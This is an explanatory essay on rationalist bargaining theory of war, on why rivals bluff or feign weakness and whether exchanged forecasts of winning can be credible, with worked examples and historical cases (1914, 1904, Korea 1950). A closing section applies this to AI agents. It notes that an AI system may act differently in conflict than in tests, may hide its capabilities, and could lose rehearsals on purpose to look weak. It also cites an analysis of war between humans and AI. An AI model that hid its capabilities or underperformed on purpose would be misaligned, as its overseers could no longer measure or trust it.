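# Incentives to misrepresent strength and the credibility of exchanged conflict forecasts

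## What would an honest exchange of conflict forecasts achieve?

A conflict forecast is a stated estimate of the probability that a named side would win if two rivals fought out their dispute. Governments form such estimates before wars and litigants before trials, and AI agents that bargain on somebody's behalf may have to form them too. Fighting is wasteful, so two rivals that agree on how a fight would probably end can divide the prize accordingly and keep the resources they would have lost by fighting. But each side gains when the other misjudges its strength, which gives each a reason to doubt the other's forecast. An honest exchange is the benchmark for measuring how much harm this incentive to mislead does.

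### The bargaining range

The standard account in political science, Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), treats war as a costly lottery in which one side wins the whole prize and both bear costs whatever the result. A side's war value is its expected gain from fighting, which equals its probability of winning times the prize, minus its own cost. In Fearon's example, two people can split $100 by agreement or pay $20 each for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

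This range of settlements cannot be empty if the two sides share one estimate of their chances. Call the sides A and B, the prize V, A's win probability p, and the costs of fighting c for A and d for B. A prefers to settle if it gets more than pV − c, and B prefers to settle if A gets less than pV + d. The gap between these limits is c + d, the combined cost of fighting. A split in proportion to the win probabilities, which gives A pV, lies inside the range for any positive c and d. Rivals who agree on p can therefore identify a settlement that both prefer to fighting, even if neither knows the other's resolve, meaning the fighting costs it would accept for what is in dispute.

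Fearon assumes for this result that there is one true probability of winning, that neither side likes to gamble, and that the prize can be divided. He also describes a cause of war that forecasts cannot remove, the commitment problem, in which one side would later have reason to break the bargain. An honest exchange of forecasts helps only when the two sides fail to reach a bargain because their estimates differ.

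How much difference is too much? Let A put its own chances at p and B put its own at r. A insists on at least pV − c and B on at least rV − d, and these two demands fit into the prize only if

p + r ≤ 1 + (c + d)/V.

Above that limit, the range disappears. If both people in the $100 example feel certain of victory, their estimates sum to 2, which exceeds the limit of 1.4. Each holds out for $80, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Below the limit, disagreement does no harm, because the costs of fighting leave room for a split that both prefer to fighting.

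Suppose now that only one side knows the balance of strength. A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and fighting costs each of them 10. B is one of two equally likely types, where a type is the set of private facts about a side. If B is strong, it wins 80% of the time, and if it is weak, it wins 20% of the time. Only B knows its type. A knows only the odds, so it puts its own chance of winning at 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Assume that any settlement falls at the midpoint of the range that A's belief implies. The figures below are simple arithmetic on Fearon's model and are not taken from a source.

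| What A believes | A's win probability | A's war value | B's war value, as A sees it | Range for A's share | Settlement (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is strong | 20% | 10 | 70 | 10 to 30 | 20, 80 |
| B is weak | 80% | 70 | 10 | 70 to 90 | 80, 20 |
| Either, with equal odds | 50% | 40 | 40 on average | 40 to 60 | 50, 50 |

If B is strong, the two estimates sum to 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, which is above the limit of 1.2. A wants at least 40 and B at least 70, but there is only 100 to share. They fight, and A ends up with 10 on average and B with 70, although a split of 20 and 80 would have left each of them 10 better off. A weak B accepts the even split, since fighting is worth only 10 to it. So half the time, the pair loses 20 because A doesn't know B's strength.

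A would still risk war with a strong B if it chose its own offer instead of following the midway rule. Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* shows that an uninformed side making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer satisfies a strong opponent only if the probability of facing one exceeds a threshold. In the example above, that threshold is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Offering B 70 is safe and leaves A with 30. Offering 10 leaves A with 90 if B is weak and a war worth 10 if B is strong, which averages 50 at even odds. A therefore makes the lower offer, and B fights if it is strong.

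An honest forecast from B would remove the problem if A believed it. If a strong B says it has an 80% chance of winning and A believes it, A lowers its estimate of its own chances to 0.2. The two estimates then sum to 1, and the parties settle with 20 for A and 80 for B. If a weak B says "20%", they also settle without a fight, with 80 for A and 20 for B, but B gets 30 less than it would have by saying nothing. Fearon makes the general point that since rivals can talk, lack of information cannot by itself explain a war, and the explanation has to lie in whatever stops them from disclosing what they know.

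### Why honest rivals end up with one estimate

In the example above, a single message is enough because A has no private information to weigh against B's. Real rivals usually both have some. Each may have watched its own troops exercise, for example. Neither should then simply adopt the other's forecast, and it is not obvious that exchanging forecasts would make them converge.

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two sides have a common prior, and the posterior each assigns to some event is common knowledge between them, then the two posteriors are equal, even if they rest on entirely different evidence. A common prior is the set of probabilities both sides start from before either receives private information. A posterior is a side's probability after it has taken its private information into account. A fact is common knowledge if both sides know it, both know that the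 other knows it, both know that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

The proof treats each side's private information as dividing the possible states of the world into cells. A side learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states within that cell apart. The proof then considers the smallest set of states that contains the true one and consists of whole cells for both sides. If A's posterior q for an event is common knowledge, A must hold q in every one of its cells inside the set. The event's probability given the whole set is an average of A's posteriors in those cells, so it is also q. The same reasoning applied to B shows that this probability equals B's posterior. Since the event has only one probability given that set, the two posteriors are equal.

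Knowing each other's probabilities is not enough to make two people agree, as Aumann shows with four equally likely states w, x, y and z. The first person can tell only whether the state is in {w, x} or {y, z}, and the second can tell only whether it is in {w, x, y} or is z. The event is {w, z} and the true state is w. The first person's posterior is then 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But the second person cannot be sure that the first knows this, because the state could be y, in which case the first would not know whether the second's posterior was 1/3 or 1.

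According to Aumann, two people can make their private posteriors common knowledge by telling each other what they are, provided they trust each other. Friends comparing notes can take that trust for granted, but between rivals the success of the exchange depends on it.

Agreement may also take more than one exchange. Aumann imagines two people who know nothing about a coin's bias and each toss it once in private, one getting heads and the other tails. Their posteriors for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these, each can work out the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. If each had made several tosses without knowing how many the other had made, a reported 2/3 could mean one head in one toss or three heads in four, so they would have to keep revising and reporting. In 1982 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that this process must end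 in a common posterior if the two people share a prior and each person's information can take only finitely many forms. They also showed that, for any number of steps, there are cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting posteriors until the last step and then agree.

### One exchange, and one lie

When one side hears the other's forecast, it rules out every state of the world in which the other would have given a different forecast. A small example shows how much two sides can learn from each other by exchanging only numbers.

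Suppose two sides, A and B, face nine equally likely states. A would win a fight in states 3 and 4 and lose in the others. A can tell only which of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the true state, and B can tell only which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. Both sides know both sets of groups and the states in which A would win. The true state is 1, so A knows only that it is in {1, 2, 3}, and B only that it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}.

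A speaks first and gives its win probability as 1/3, since one of its three possible states is a win. A would have said the same in {4, 5, 6} and would have said 0 in {7, 8, 9}, so B can rule out 7, 8 and 9. This does not help B, because its own cell already excluded them. Two of B's four possible states are wins for A, so B puts A's win probability at 1/2.

A can infer from B's answer that the state is neither 5 nor 6, because in either of those states B, having already ruled out 7 and 8, would have said 0. A is in the cell {1, 2, 3} and had already ruled out 5 and 6, so it learns nothing and repeats its forecast of 1/3. The repeated forecast still gives B new information. If A were in {4, 5, 6}, it would now know that the state was 4 and that it was certain to win, and it would say 1. B therefore rules out state 4. That leaves 1, 2 and 3, in one of which A wins, so B lowers its forecast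 from 1/2 to 1/3. The two now agree, and further exchanges would change nothing.

With a prize of 100, the midway settlement would now give A about 33.

Now suppose A lies in its second message and says 1 instead of 1/3. B reasons as before. An honest A says 1 at this point only in state 4, so B concludes that the state is 4 and that A is certain to win. If fighting leaves each side 10 worse off, B will now expect A to refuse anything below 90. B can't detect the lie from the exchange, because two honest parties would have produced the same figures, 1/3, 1/2, 1, in state 4, which B had considered possible all along. B would have detected a claim of 0.9, since an honest A says either 1/3 or 1 at that turn. A successful lie has to match what an honest speaker would have said in some other state, and a speaker that knows the cells can always work out which statements would do so. Only a fight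 would refute A's claim, and B doesn't want to start one because it is now convinced that it would lose.

A theorem in *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) suggests that this is not peculiar to the nine states. Almost any finite sequence of probabilities stated in turn, however erratic, could open a conversation between two perfectly rational and honest people. The one exception involves the boldest claim, certainty. If one speaker states 0 or 1, a rational partner who trusts the speaker must agree immediately, because claiming certainty amounts to claiming proof. An outsider who has only the transcript therefore has very little basis for judging whether the speakers are rational and honest.

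### The length of the conversation and its terms

Honest rivals could reach approximate agreement in a manageable number of messages. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two people with a common prior can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. For estimates within 0.1 of each other with 90% probability, that is 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. The bound does not depend on how much each person knows, so it would be the same for two general staffs with extensive secret intelligence. The same order of messages suffices even if each message is only a two-bit summary of the speaker's estimate.

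Computation is a harder limit. Aaronson gives a procedure by which agents with limited computing power can imitate the ideal conversation, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he concedes that it is not practical. Each agent must also know what kinds of evidence the other might hold and what forecast the other would give on seeing each. Without that knowledge, an agent can't infer the evidence behind the other's forecast. Aumann and Aaronson both deal with this formally by including how each person gets information in the description of the world. Two militaries that hide the existence of some of their programmes are far from knowing this about each other.

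Aaronson states the theorem for honest agents. One of the reasons he gives for why people escape it is that they may not report their opinions candidly, or may not trust others to do so. His bound on the length of a conversation therefore applies only when the participants are honest.

He also remarks that two agents who ignored their evidence and both said 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages. Rivals who both believed 1/2 could settle even if they were wrong, because the bargaining range requires only that they share an estimate, whether or not it is accurate. But a strong B that says 1/2 without believing it still expects 70 from a fight and will refuse 50.

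*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) drops the common prior, the assumption that most critics of Aumann attack. It studies two parties, Alice and Bob, who see different features of the same case. Each day they take turns stating predictions over several rounds, without showing each other the features, and at the end of the day both learn the true outcome. In place of a common prior, the protocol relies on a test of each party's record, which the paper calls conversation swap regret. Across all the days on which Bob answered a particular prediction of Alice's with a particular prediction of his own, his squared error must be no greater than that of the best rule, from some fixed class, that uses only his own features. Alice must pass the same test.

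When both do, a small number of rounds yields predictions as accurate as the best rule in a benchmark class that uses both parties' features, provided that whenever some joint rule beats a constant guess, a rule based on one party's features alone does too. An example from the same paper shows the reason for this condition. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one random bit, and the outcome depends on whether the bits match. Each says 1/2, so they agree at once, and neither learns the outcome, which they could have worked out by showing each other their bits. An earlier protocol from 2025, which Collina and colleagues build on, secured agreement without a prior but did not guarantee that the parties would pool what they know.

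These protocols rely less on a speaker's honesty than Aumann's theorem does, because a party that habitually overstated its chances would fail the test. Two problems still limit their use between rivals. First, the protocols assume that both parties pass the test, but give a party that benefits from the other's error no reason to do so. Second, the test requires outcomes. A hospital learns whether the patient had the disease, but rivals that settle never learn who would have won, so even a hundred peaceful settlements would provide no outcomes for scoring their forecasts.

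### Inference from the willingness to fight

A state can learn from a rival without believing the rival's claims. Fey and Ramsay argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that a rival's readiness to fight is evidence of its strength, and that rational opponents who take this evidence seriously will not go to war because their estimates differ.

The argument starts with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee; if either declines, nothing happens. A naive Alice plays on a 4, 5 or 6, since she then expects to win. But if Bob reasons the same way, he agrees only when he has at least a 4, so Alice's 4 can do no better than tie. She should therefore decline with a 4, and so should Bob. A 5 can then do no better than tie, so both should decline with a 5 too. That leaves only a 6 against a 6,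 which is a certain tie with a fee to pay, so neither plays whatever they roll.

The general proof follows the pattern of the "no-trade" theorems in economics, under which two rational people cannot have common knowledge that both expect to profit from the same bet. War is public, so when it breaks out, both sides know they are in one of the states of the world that lead to war. Averaged over those states, each side must expect at least as much from fighting, after costs, as from settling. The two sides' win probabilities sum to 1, and so do their shares in a settlement, so adding their expectations together would require 1 to be at least 1 plus the costs of war, which is impossible. The argument assumes that the two sides have a common prior and that either can choose the settlement even when the other stands firm. Fey and Ramsay extend it to decision-makers who ignore bad news.

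In the example of A and B, only a strong B would turn down an even split. When B stands firm, A therefore learns that B is strong, even though they have exchanged no forecasts. Fighting is then worth 10 to A instead of 40, so A accepts the 50. Political scientists dispute whether this result holds where either side can start a war alone. Slantchev and Tarar object that the model lets A impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (Fey and Ramsay 2016) finds that when the parties bargain over the terms, mutual optimism is at best a partial explanation of war.

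## Why would a rival misstate its chances of winning?

If rivals could trust each other's word, they would not need to infer strength from a willingness to fight. Fearon tries to explain why they can't. He starts from the historian Geoffrey Blainey's claim that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Blainey blamed such disagreements on national moods with no basis in fact. Military analysts might also draw different conclusions from the same facts, because war is complicated. Or each government might know things the other doesn't, such as how good its troops are, how long its people would put up with a war, or what other states intend to do.

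Fully rational governments can disagree about their chances of winning only if they have different private information. Fearon relies on the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should hold the same beliefs about it. Aumann's theorem, which Fearon cites, follows from the same doctrine. Governments may also disagree because patriotic feeling biases them or because the problem is too complex for their analysts, but in those cases they are not fully rational.

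That still doesn't explain why they fight, since they could pool what they know. A government with secrets should realise that its rival has secrets too, and that its own estimate is suspect until it knows them. The same puzzle arises over resolve. Two states can agree about who would win and still go to war because one seizes something in the mistaken belief that the other won't fight for it, even though it could have asked first.

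Fearon argues that each side may lie about its chances of winning to get good terms, even though wanting to avoid the costs of war gives it a reason to tell the truth.

### What a bluff is worth

In the running example, a weak B gets 20 in a settlement if it admits its weakness and 80 if it passes for strong. The lie therefore shifts 60 of the prize of 100 from A to B. A accepts the remaining 20 because it believes fighting would bring it only 10, when fighting would in fact have brought it 70.

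A weak B can gain from lying even if A usually doesn't believe it. Suppose that B has to fight when A disbelieves the claim, and that fighting is worth 10 to a weak B. If A believes the claim with probability π, B expects 80π + 10(1 − π), which is more than the 20 it would get by being honest whenever π is above 1/7. A weak B would therefore gain by claiming an 80% chance of winning even if A disbelieved the claim five times out of six.

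A weak B's incentive to exaggerate also hurts a strong B. Both want A to hear that B has an 80% chance of winning, though this is true only of the strong B, and A can't tell them apart from the figure alone. In Fearon's model, an announcement that B can make without giving anything up doesn't change the risk of war.

States may also exaggerate to impress others outside the dispute. Fearon notes that a leader who makes concessions to one rival may lead others to think he has a lot to lose by fighting, and that some accounts explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes a cruder exaggeration, in which the Soviet Union reportedly had the same fighter planes fly over a military parade, circle back beyond the horizon and fly over again so that foreign observers would overestimate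 their number.

A motive to bluff does not always lead to war. If a strong B won 55% of the time and a weak B 45%, a weak B would still gain 10 by passing for strong. But a strong B would expect only 45 from fighting, so it would accept the even split and there would be no war. *War Is in the Error Term* objects more broadly that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this view, an element of chance always remains, and explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

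### Reasons to look weak

A side may also want its rival to underestimate it. Fearon observes that a state might hide its forces or plans because a rival that knew about them could exploit a weak point or spoil a first strike. It might also hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. In 1995 he wrote that no one had yet worked out the theory of such concealment. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) develops a version of it to explain China's entry into the Korean War.

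In the autumn of 1950, the United States was deciding whether to pursue the beaten North Korean army across the 38th parallel and unify Korea. China wanted to prevent this and might have done so by displaying its army. Instead it sent muted warnings through a channel it knew the Americans distrusted, and secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea over mountain roads. The troops hid by day, and if they had to march in daylight, they stood still whenever an aircraft passed overhead. In late November, the American command estimated the Chinese force at no more than about 70,000, against more than 440,000 United Nations troops. General MacArthur then launched an offensive meant to end the war by Christmas, but a mass Chinese counterattack defeated it.

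Slantchev's explanation is that a visible army might have deterred the Americans but would also have given their air force a target. In his model, one side knows whether it is strong and makes a single demand. The other side can accept the demand, or reject it and then decide whether to make extra preparations before the fighting starts. These preparations are worthwhile only against a strong opponent. A strong side sometimes makes a large demand, which reveals its strength and carries a high risk of war against a prepared enemy. At other times, it makes the same small demand as a weak side. It then gets worse terms if the other side accepts, but faces an unprepared enemy if the other side refuses.

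The running example shows the same conflict once A can prepare. Suppose that by spending 12, A can cut a strong B's chance of winning from 80% to 60%, and that preparing has no effect on a weak B. (These figures are simple arithmetic, not Slantchev's.) If B is equally likely to be strong or weak, preparing gains A 10 on average, which is less than the 12 it would spend, so A doesn't prepare. If B proves that it is strong, A will prepare for any war, and fighting is then worth 18 to A and 50 to B. The midway settlement gives B 66. But a strong B that attacks without warning expects 70, so it prefers a war that wastes 20 to an honest settlement. A would rather give B 75 than face a surprise attack, which would leave A with only 10, but B can't ask for the 75 because asking would warn A, who would then prepare.

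Slantchev also finds that strong sides feign weakness less often when a successful deception would hurt the other side more. An opponent with a lot to lose from being caught unprepared will prepare on a slight suspicion, which makes the deception less useful.

Feigned weakness also undermines the inference Fey and Ramsay rely on, that a rival's readiness to fight is evidence of its strength. A state that has made its rival confident by appearing weak cannot infer from that confidence that the rival is strong. Slantchev concludes that in such a case war may be the only way to correct the two sides' estimates.

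### Why a standard discount fails

If every speaker exaggerated by the same amount, the listener could subtract that amount and recover the truth, as buyers do with asking prices. But a speaker who expects this discount can exaggerate more to offset it. And when some speakers understate their strength, the listener doesn't know whether to adjust a claim down or up.

Suppose B tells A that its chance of winning is 50%. B might be weak and have added 30 points to its true chance of 20%, or strong and have taken 30 points off its true chance of 80%. If A subtracts 30 points, it gets the weak B right but underestimates the strong B by 60 points. If it adds 30, it makes the opposite mistake. When the two lies are equally likely, the best A can do is return to the even odds it started with.

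The possibility of feigned weakness also makes admissions of weakness unreliable. If B could gain only by looking strong, A could believe B's admission of weakness, because no strong B would make one. But a strong B might make one if it were planning a surprise. Slantchev similarly concludes that a rival that passes up a costly show of strength may be weak or may be hiding its strength.

### Lies about strength and lies about resolve

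Lies about strength and lies about resolve can both win concessions, but they affect the listener differently. B's strength affects what both A and B would get from a fight, while B's resolve affects only B's payoff. Suppose everyone knows B would win half the time, but only B knows whether fighting would cost it 10 or 30. The higher cost makes B less resolved. The lower half of the table shows this case, and the upper half shows the running example.

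| B's secret | A's war value | B's war value | Settlement (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B wins 20% of the time | 70 | 10 | 80, 20 |
| B wins 80% of the time | 10 | 70 | 20, 80 |
| Fighting costs B 30 | 40 | 20 | 60, 40 |
| Fighting costs B 10 | 40 | 40 | 50, 50 |

If an irresolute B passes for resolute, it gains 10. The deception hurts A, but the 50 A receives is still more than the 40 it would expect from fighting. A lie about strength gains B 60 and leaves A with 20, far less than the 70 A would have expected from fighting had it known the truth. A false claim of strength misleads A about its own prospects as well as B's.

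Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, show that disputes are also harder to settle peacefully when the two sides keep their strength secret than when they keep only their resolve secret. They consider every bargaining procedure that leaves each side free to reject the outcome and fight. If only resolve is secret, at least one such procedure always avoids war. An arbitrator proposes a division in line with the publicly known odds of winning, and both sides accept it whatever fighting would cost them. The terms cannot depend on resolve, because if claiming a certain level of resolve got a side better terms without any risk of war, that side would make the claim whatever its true resolve.

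If strength is secret, the arbitrator has no public odds to use. A settlement that always keeps the peace still has to give every type of B the same expected share, which has to satisfy the strongest type. In the running example, a strong B demands 70 and A, at even odds, demands 40. Together these exceed the prize, so no procedure that depends on B's own report can rule out war. If fighting cost each side 15 instead of 10, the demands would fall to 65 and 35, and a fixed split would satisfy everyone. In this example, Fey and Ramsay's general condition requires the combined costs of war to be at least 30, the value of the difference between A's 50% chance of winning against an unknown B and its 20% chance against a strong one. At 10 each, the costs total only 20.

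States have been uncertain about a rival's intentions in some cases and about its strength in others. Fey and Ramsay describe the British Foreign Office in the 1930s as fairly well informed about German armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go. In 1973, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight if attacked, but didn't know how well it would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

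### 1914 and 1904

Fearon's main example of hidden resolve is the crisis of July 1914. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, and the outcome depended on whether Russia and Britain would fight. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary, Jagow, had dismissed such warnings three days earlier, writing to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have issued the same warning whether it meant to fight or was bluffing.

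On 26 July, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, worried that France and Britain might back Russia because they thought Germany's threat of war was a bluff and were bluffing in response. He also wanted to hide the extent of German support for Austria, because revealing it would make Germany look like the aggressor, and he could lose the support of the Social Democrats at home and of the British public. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with a British proposal for a peace conference. Fearon suggests that this may be why the British foreign secretary, Grey, did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

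The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows how a state can be unable to reveal its strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. At the council that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimates add up to nearly 1.5, so by the formula for the bargaining range, a peaceful settlement was possible only if the combined costs of war came to nearly half the value of what was at stake.

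Japan had good reasons for its estimate of its chances against Russia. Its intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its army. According to Fearon, most historians of the war think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had too. But Russia had no reason to believe anything Japan said about the quality of its own troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win.

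The case does not fit the theory perfectly. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *The Russo-Japanese War*, call the case a failure of rational bargaining theory, because the two governments missed an obvious exchange of concessions although many conditions favoured a bargain. Fearon can reply that rivals miss such bargains precisely because strength is hidden. But he also quotes a historian who says many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt. That historian thinks Japanese secrecy may have encouraged the contempt, which would support Fearon. If the contempt was plain prejudice, better information might not have corrected it, and Blainey's explanation would fit better.

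### What an AI agent could hide

An AI agent in a dispute might know more than its rival about its own skills, plans, and resources, or about the lowest offer it would accept. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a future conflict between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities. He argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win.

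One reason is that AI capabilities are hard to measure. Developers test systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or questions, but there is no obvious way to convert a benchmark score into a probability of winning a war. The war might be fought over computer networks instead of territory, and there would be no earlier war like it to learn from. Outsiders also have little insight into how a system would pursue a goal, because its strategies emerge from training and nobody writes them down. A system may also behave differently in a conflict than it did in tests.

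Goldstein recognises that uncertainty does not always lead to disagreement. If B knew no more about its own strength than A does, both would put B's chances at 50%, and they would split the prize evenly without a fight. A system that nobody understands, including the system itself, has no private information about its strength to misrepresent. The danger Fearon describes arises only if one side knows more than the other, and Goldstein does include knowledge of their own capabilities among the skills of the systems he has in mind.

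Goldstein gives two further reasons for disagreement. Humans and AI systems may analyse the same data in very different ways, and humans may be overconfident because they cannot imagine AI as anything but docile. By Fearon's standards, these are failures of reasoning, and an honest exchange of information might not correct them. Goldstein is closer to Fearon in suggesting that a bluff may have a larger effect when the listener has little idea what the other side can do. The running example supports this, since passing for strong is worth 60 when B's true chance could be 20% or 80%, but only 10 when it could be 45% or 55%.

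Some of the relevant facts are visible from outside. The LessWrong essay, which deals with states competing to build advanced AI, notes that a rival can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images and public sources, much as it can count tanks. Without a spy inside the leading project, it is far harder to find out which algorithms are running there and what the resulting systems can do, especially if the developer keeps its best models for internal use.

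The problem could still be smaller for AI agents than for states in some ways. Two agents built on the same model would probably draw similar conclusions from the same evidence, so any remaining disagreement would come mainly from private information. Goldstein recommends monitoring AI capabilities more closely and building systems that analyse information in ways similar to humans. An agent whose strength lies in its computing power rather than a secret plan can show that strength without losing much of it, which Japan could not do in 1904. Software agents could also easily rehearse a contest many times, although an agent that wanted to look weak could lose the rehearsals on purpose.

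More openness is not always safer. The LessWrong essay warns that learning more about a rival's AI might make a state more alarmed and more willing to fight. Unequal openness can also hurt the more open side. Slantchev argues that democracies may be at a disadvantage in a crisis because public debate makes it hard for their leaders to hide their intentions. In his model, a resolute leader who can't feign weakness has to run a higher risk of war to get the same terms, and an irresolute one gets worse terms. An agent would be in the same position if its rivals could read it better than it could read them.

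## Can a forecast with nothing behind it carry information?

Announcing its chances of winning takes no resources, doesn't commit a side to anything and gives the other side no evidence to check. Economists call this cheap talk. A weak B has a strong motive to lie, but A might still learn something from the message. Some weak Bs might be honest, or A might treat a claim of 80% as a sign of strength without fully believing it.

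Whether B's forecast can carry information depends on the equilibria of the game. An equilibrium specifies what each type of B says and how A responds, such that neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone and A's beliefs fit the way B speaks. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, points out that every game of cheap talk has at least one equilibrium in which the listener learns nothing. If A ignores what B says, B has no reason to choose its words with care, and if B's words are unrelated to its type, A is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this babbling, and in the running example it is the only possible kind of equilibrium.

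### Both types make the same claim

Suppose A begins by taking B at its word. A weak B then gains 60 by claiming to be strong, so some weak Bs will say "80%". The more of them do so, the less the claim is worth, as the table shows. (All figures for the running example are simple arithmetic, not taken from a source.)

| Weak Bs that say "80%" | Chance that a B saying "80%" is strong | B's share after "80%" | B's share after "20%" |
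|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80 | 20 |
| One in five | 83% | 70 | 20 |
| Half | 67% | 60 | 20 |
| All | 50% | 50 | Nobody says it |

A weak B gets more by lying than by confessing, however many other weak Bs are lying, so they all end up lying. Lying starts to cause harm once more than one weak B in five claims to be strong, because the offer then falls below 70, and a strong B fights rather than accept it.

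The same reasoning covers any set of statements B might make, including vague ones. Suppose B sometimes says x and sometimes says y, and x leaves A more convinced that B is strong. Then B gets a larger share by saying x. A weak B accepts whatever share A's belief implies, because that share is always at least 20 and fighting is worth only 10 to it. A weak B would therefore never say y. Since only a strong B would say y, A would be certain that B was strong after hearing it, which contradicts the assumption that x was more convincing.

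Every statement B actually uses must therefore leave A with the same belief. A's beliefs after these statements must average to the even odds it started with, so that belief is 50%. The midway offer is then 50, so a strong B fights, and war comes half the time. A longer conversation would not help, because A would ignore B's last statement for the same reason, then the one before it, and so on back to the first.

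### Fearon's announcement result

Fearon proved a more general version of this result for a game in which A makes a single demand and B either accepts it or fights. A doesn't know how much harm fighting would do to B. Before A makes its demand, B can make one of many announcements, none of which affects either side's payoffs. Suppose that without announcements, A could make only one demand in equilibrium. Then in any equilibrium with announcements where A doesn't choose randomly among demands, A makes that same demand whatever B says, and the overall risk of war is the same as without announcements.

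The proof has three steps. A never makes a demand that is certain to bring war, because it could do better by asking for less. Now suppose two speeches led to different demands. Any type of B that would accept the larger demand would do better to give the speech that leads to the smaller one. Only types that would fight over the larger demand would then face it, so it would be certain to bring war, and A would not make it. A must therefore make the same demand after every speech. A demand that is best for A after every speech is also best for A on average, so it is the demand A would have made if it had heard nothing.

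Fearon's proof leaves two gaps. He conjectured that A never chooses at random but could not prove it. He also claims the result holds when capability is hidden, but he proved it only for hidden costs of fighting with a publicly known probability of winning.

Neither gap matters in the running example. When A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers 70 only if it puts the chance that B is strong at 75% or more, and otherwise it offers 10. If one statement made an offer of 70 more likely than another did, every weak B would choose it, so all the statements in use must make that offer equally likely. If that likelihood were above zero, every statement would have to raise A's belief that B is strong to at least 75%. That is impossible because A's belief must average 50% across the statements, so A offers 10 whatever B says.

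Fearon adds that talk can change A's beliefs without changing what A does. Suppose a strong B says "80%" seven times in ten and a weak B says it three times in ten. The claim is then informative, because it raises A's belief that B is strong from 50% to 70%. But that is still below 75%, so A offers 10 after either statement, and neither type of B gains by changing what it says.

### When the speaker wants the listener to be roughly right

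The result changes if the speaker and the listener want similar things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an informed speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. In every equilibrium, the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

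Suppose a field commander reports to a friendly general on the chance of winning a battle. The commander knows this chance, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The general wants to act on the true figure, but the commander wants him to act as if it were higher by b. Each man's loss is the square of the distance between what the general does and what that man wanted him to do. An exact report can't be honest, because a commander who expected the general to believe him would add b to the figure. A rough report, which gives only the interval containing the figure, can be honest if the intervals are wide enough that reporting the next one up would move the general further than the commander wants.

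At the boundary between two intervals, the commander must be indifferent between reporting one or the other. Wolitzky shows that in this example, this makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. If b is 0.1, the commander can credibly say whether the chance is below or above 30%, but can't be more precise. If the chance is exactly 30%, he wants the general to act on 40%, which is halfway between the 15% and 65% the general would infer from the two reports. If b is 0.25 or more, no informative report is possible.

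The commander's bias is limited, so if the true chance is 20%, he doesn't want the general to act on 90%. But a weak B wants A to estimate B's chances as high as possible, so it would misreport them however wide the intervals were. Both rivals want to avoid the costs of war, but that gives a weak B no reason to correct A's belief, because a weak B will settle whatever A believes.

Even people who want to agree with one another may exaggerate. *Truthful Communication and Exclusive Information Clubs* (Pin, 2026) models agents who each receive a noisy signal and do better when their actions are close both to the truth and to the actions of those they talk to. If everyone in a group talks to everyone else, they all have the same information and no reason to lie. But if three agents are in a line and only the middle one hears both of the others, an agent at one end does best to overstate its signal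 by a quarter, because the middle agent also listens to the agent at the other end and gives each report less weight than its sender would like. Rivals have a much stronger motive to exaggerate, since each gains from the other's error.

### Showing a willingness to negotiate

Talk can also matter when it affects whether the two sides bargain at all. Fearon acknowledges this exception and cites *Cheap Talk Can Matter in Bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons 1989), which studies a buyer and a seller who can say beforehand whether they are keen to deal. Sounding keen weakens a trader's position on the price but makes bargaining more likely. A trader with a lot to gain sounds keen and accepts the worse price, while one with little to gain holds out for a better one, so what they say reveals how much they want a deal.

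Ramsay (2011), in *Cheap Talk Diplomacy, Voluntary Negotiations, and Variable Bargaining*, applied a similar idea to war. If states can talk and then choose whether to fight at once or bargain, there is an equilibrium in which talk coordinates their actions, reveals information and changes the overall probability of war. In the standard model, cheap talk can do none of these things.

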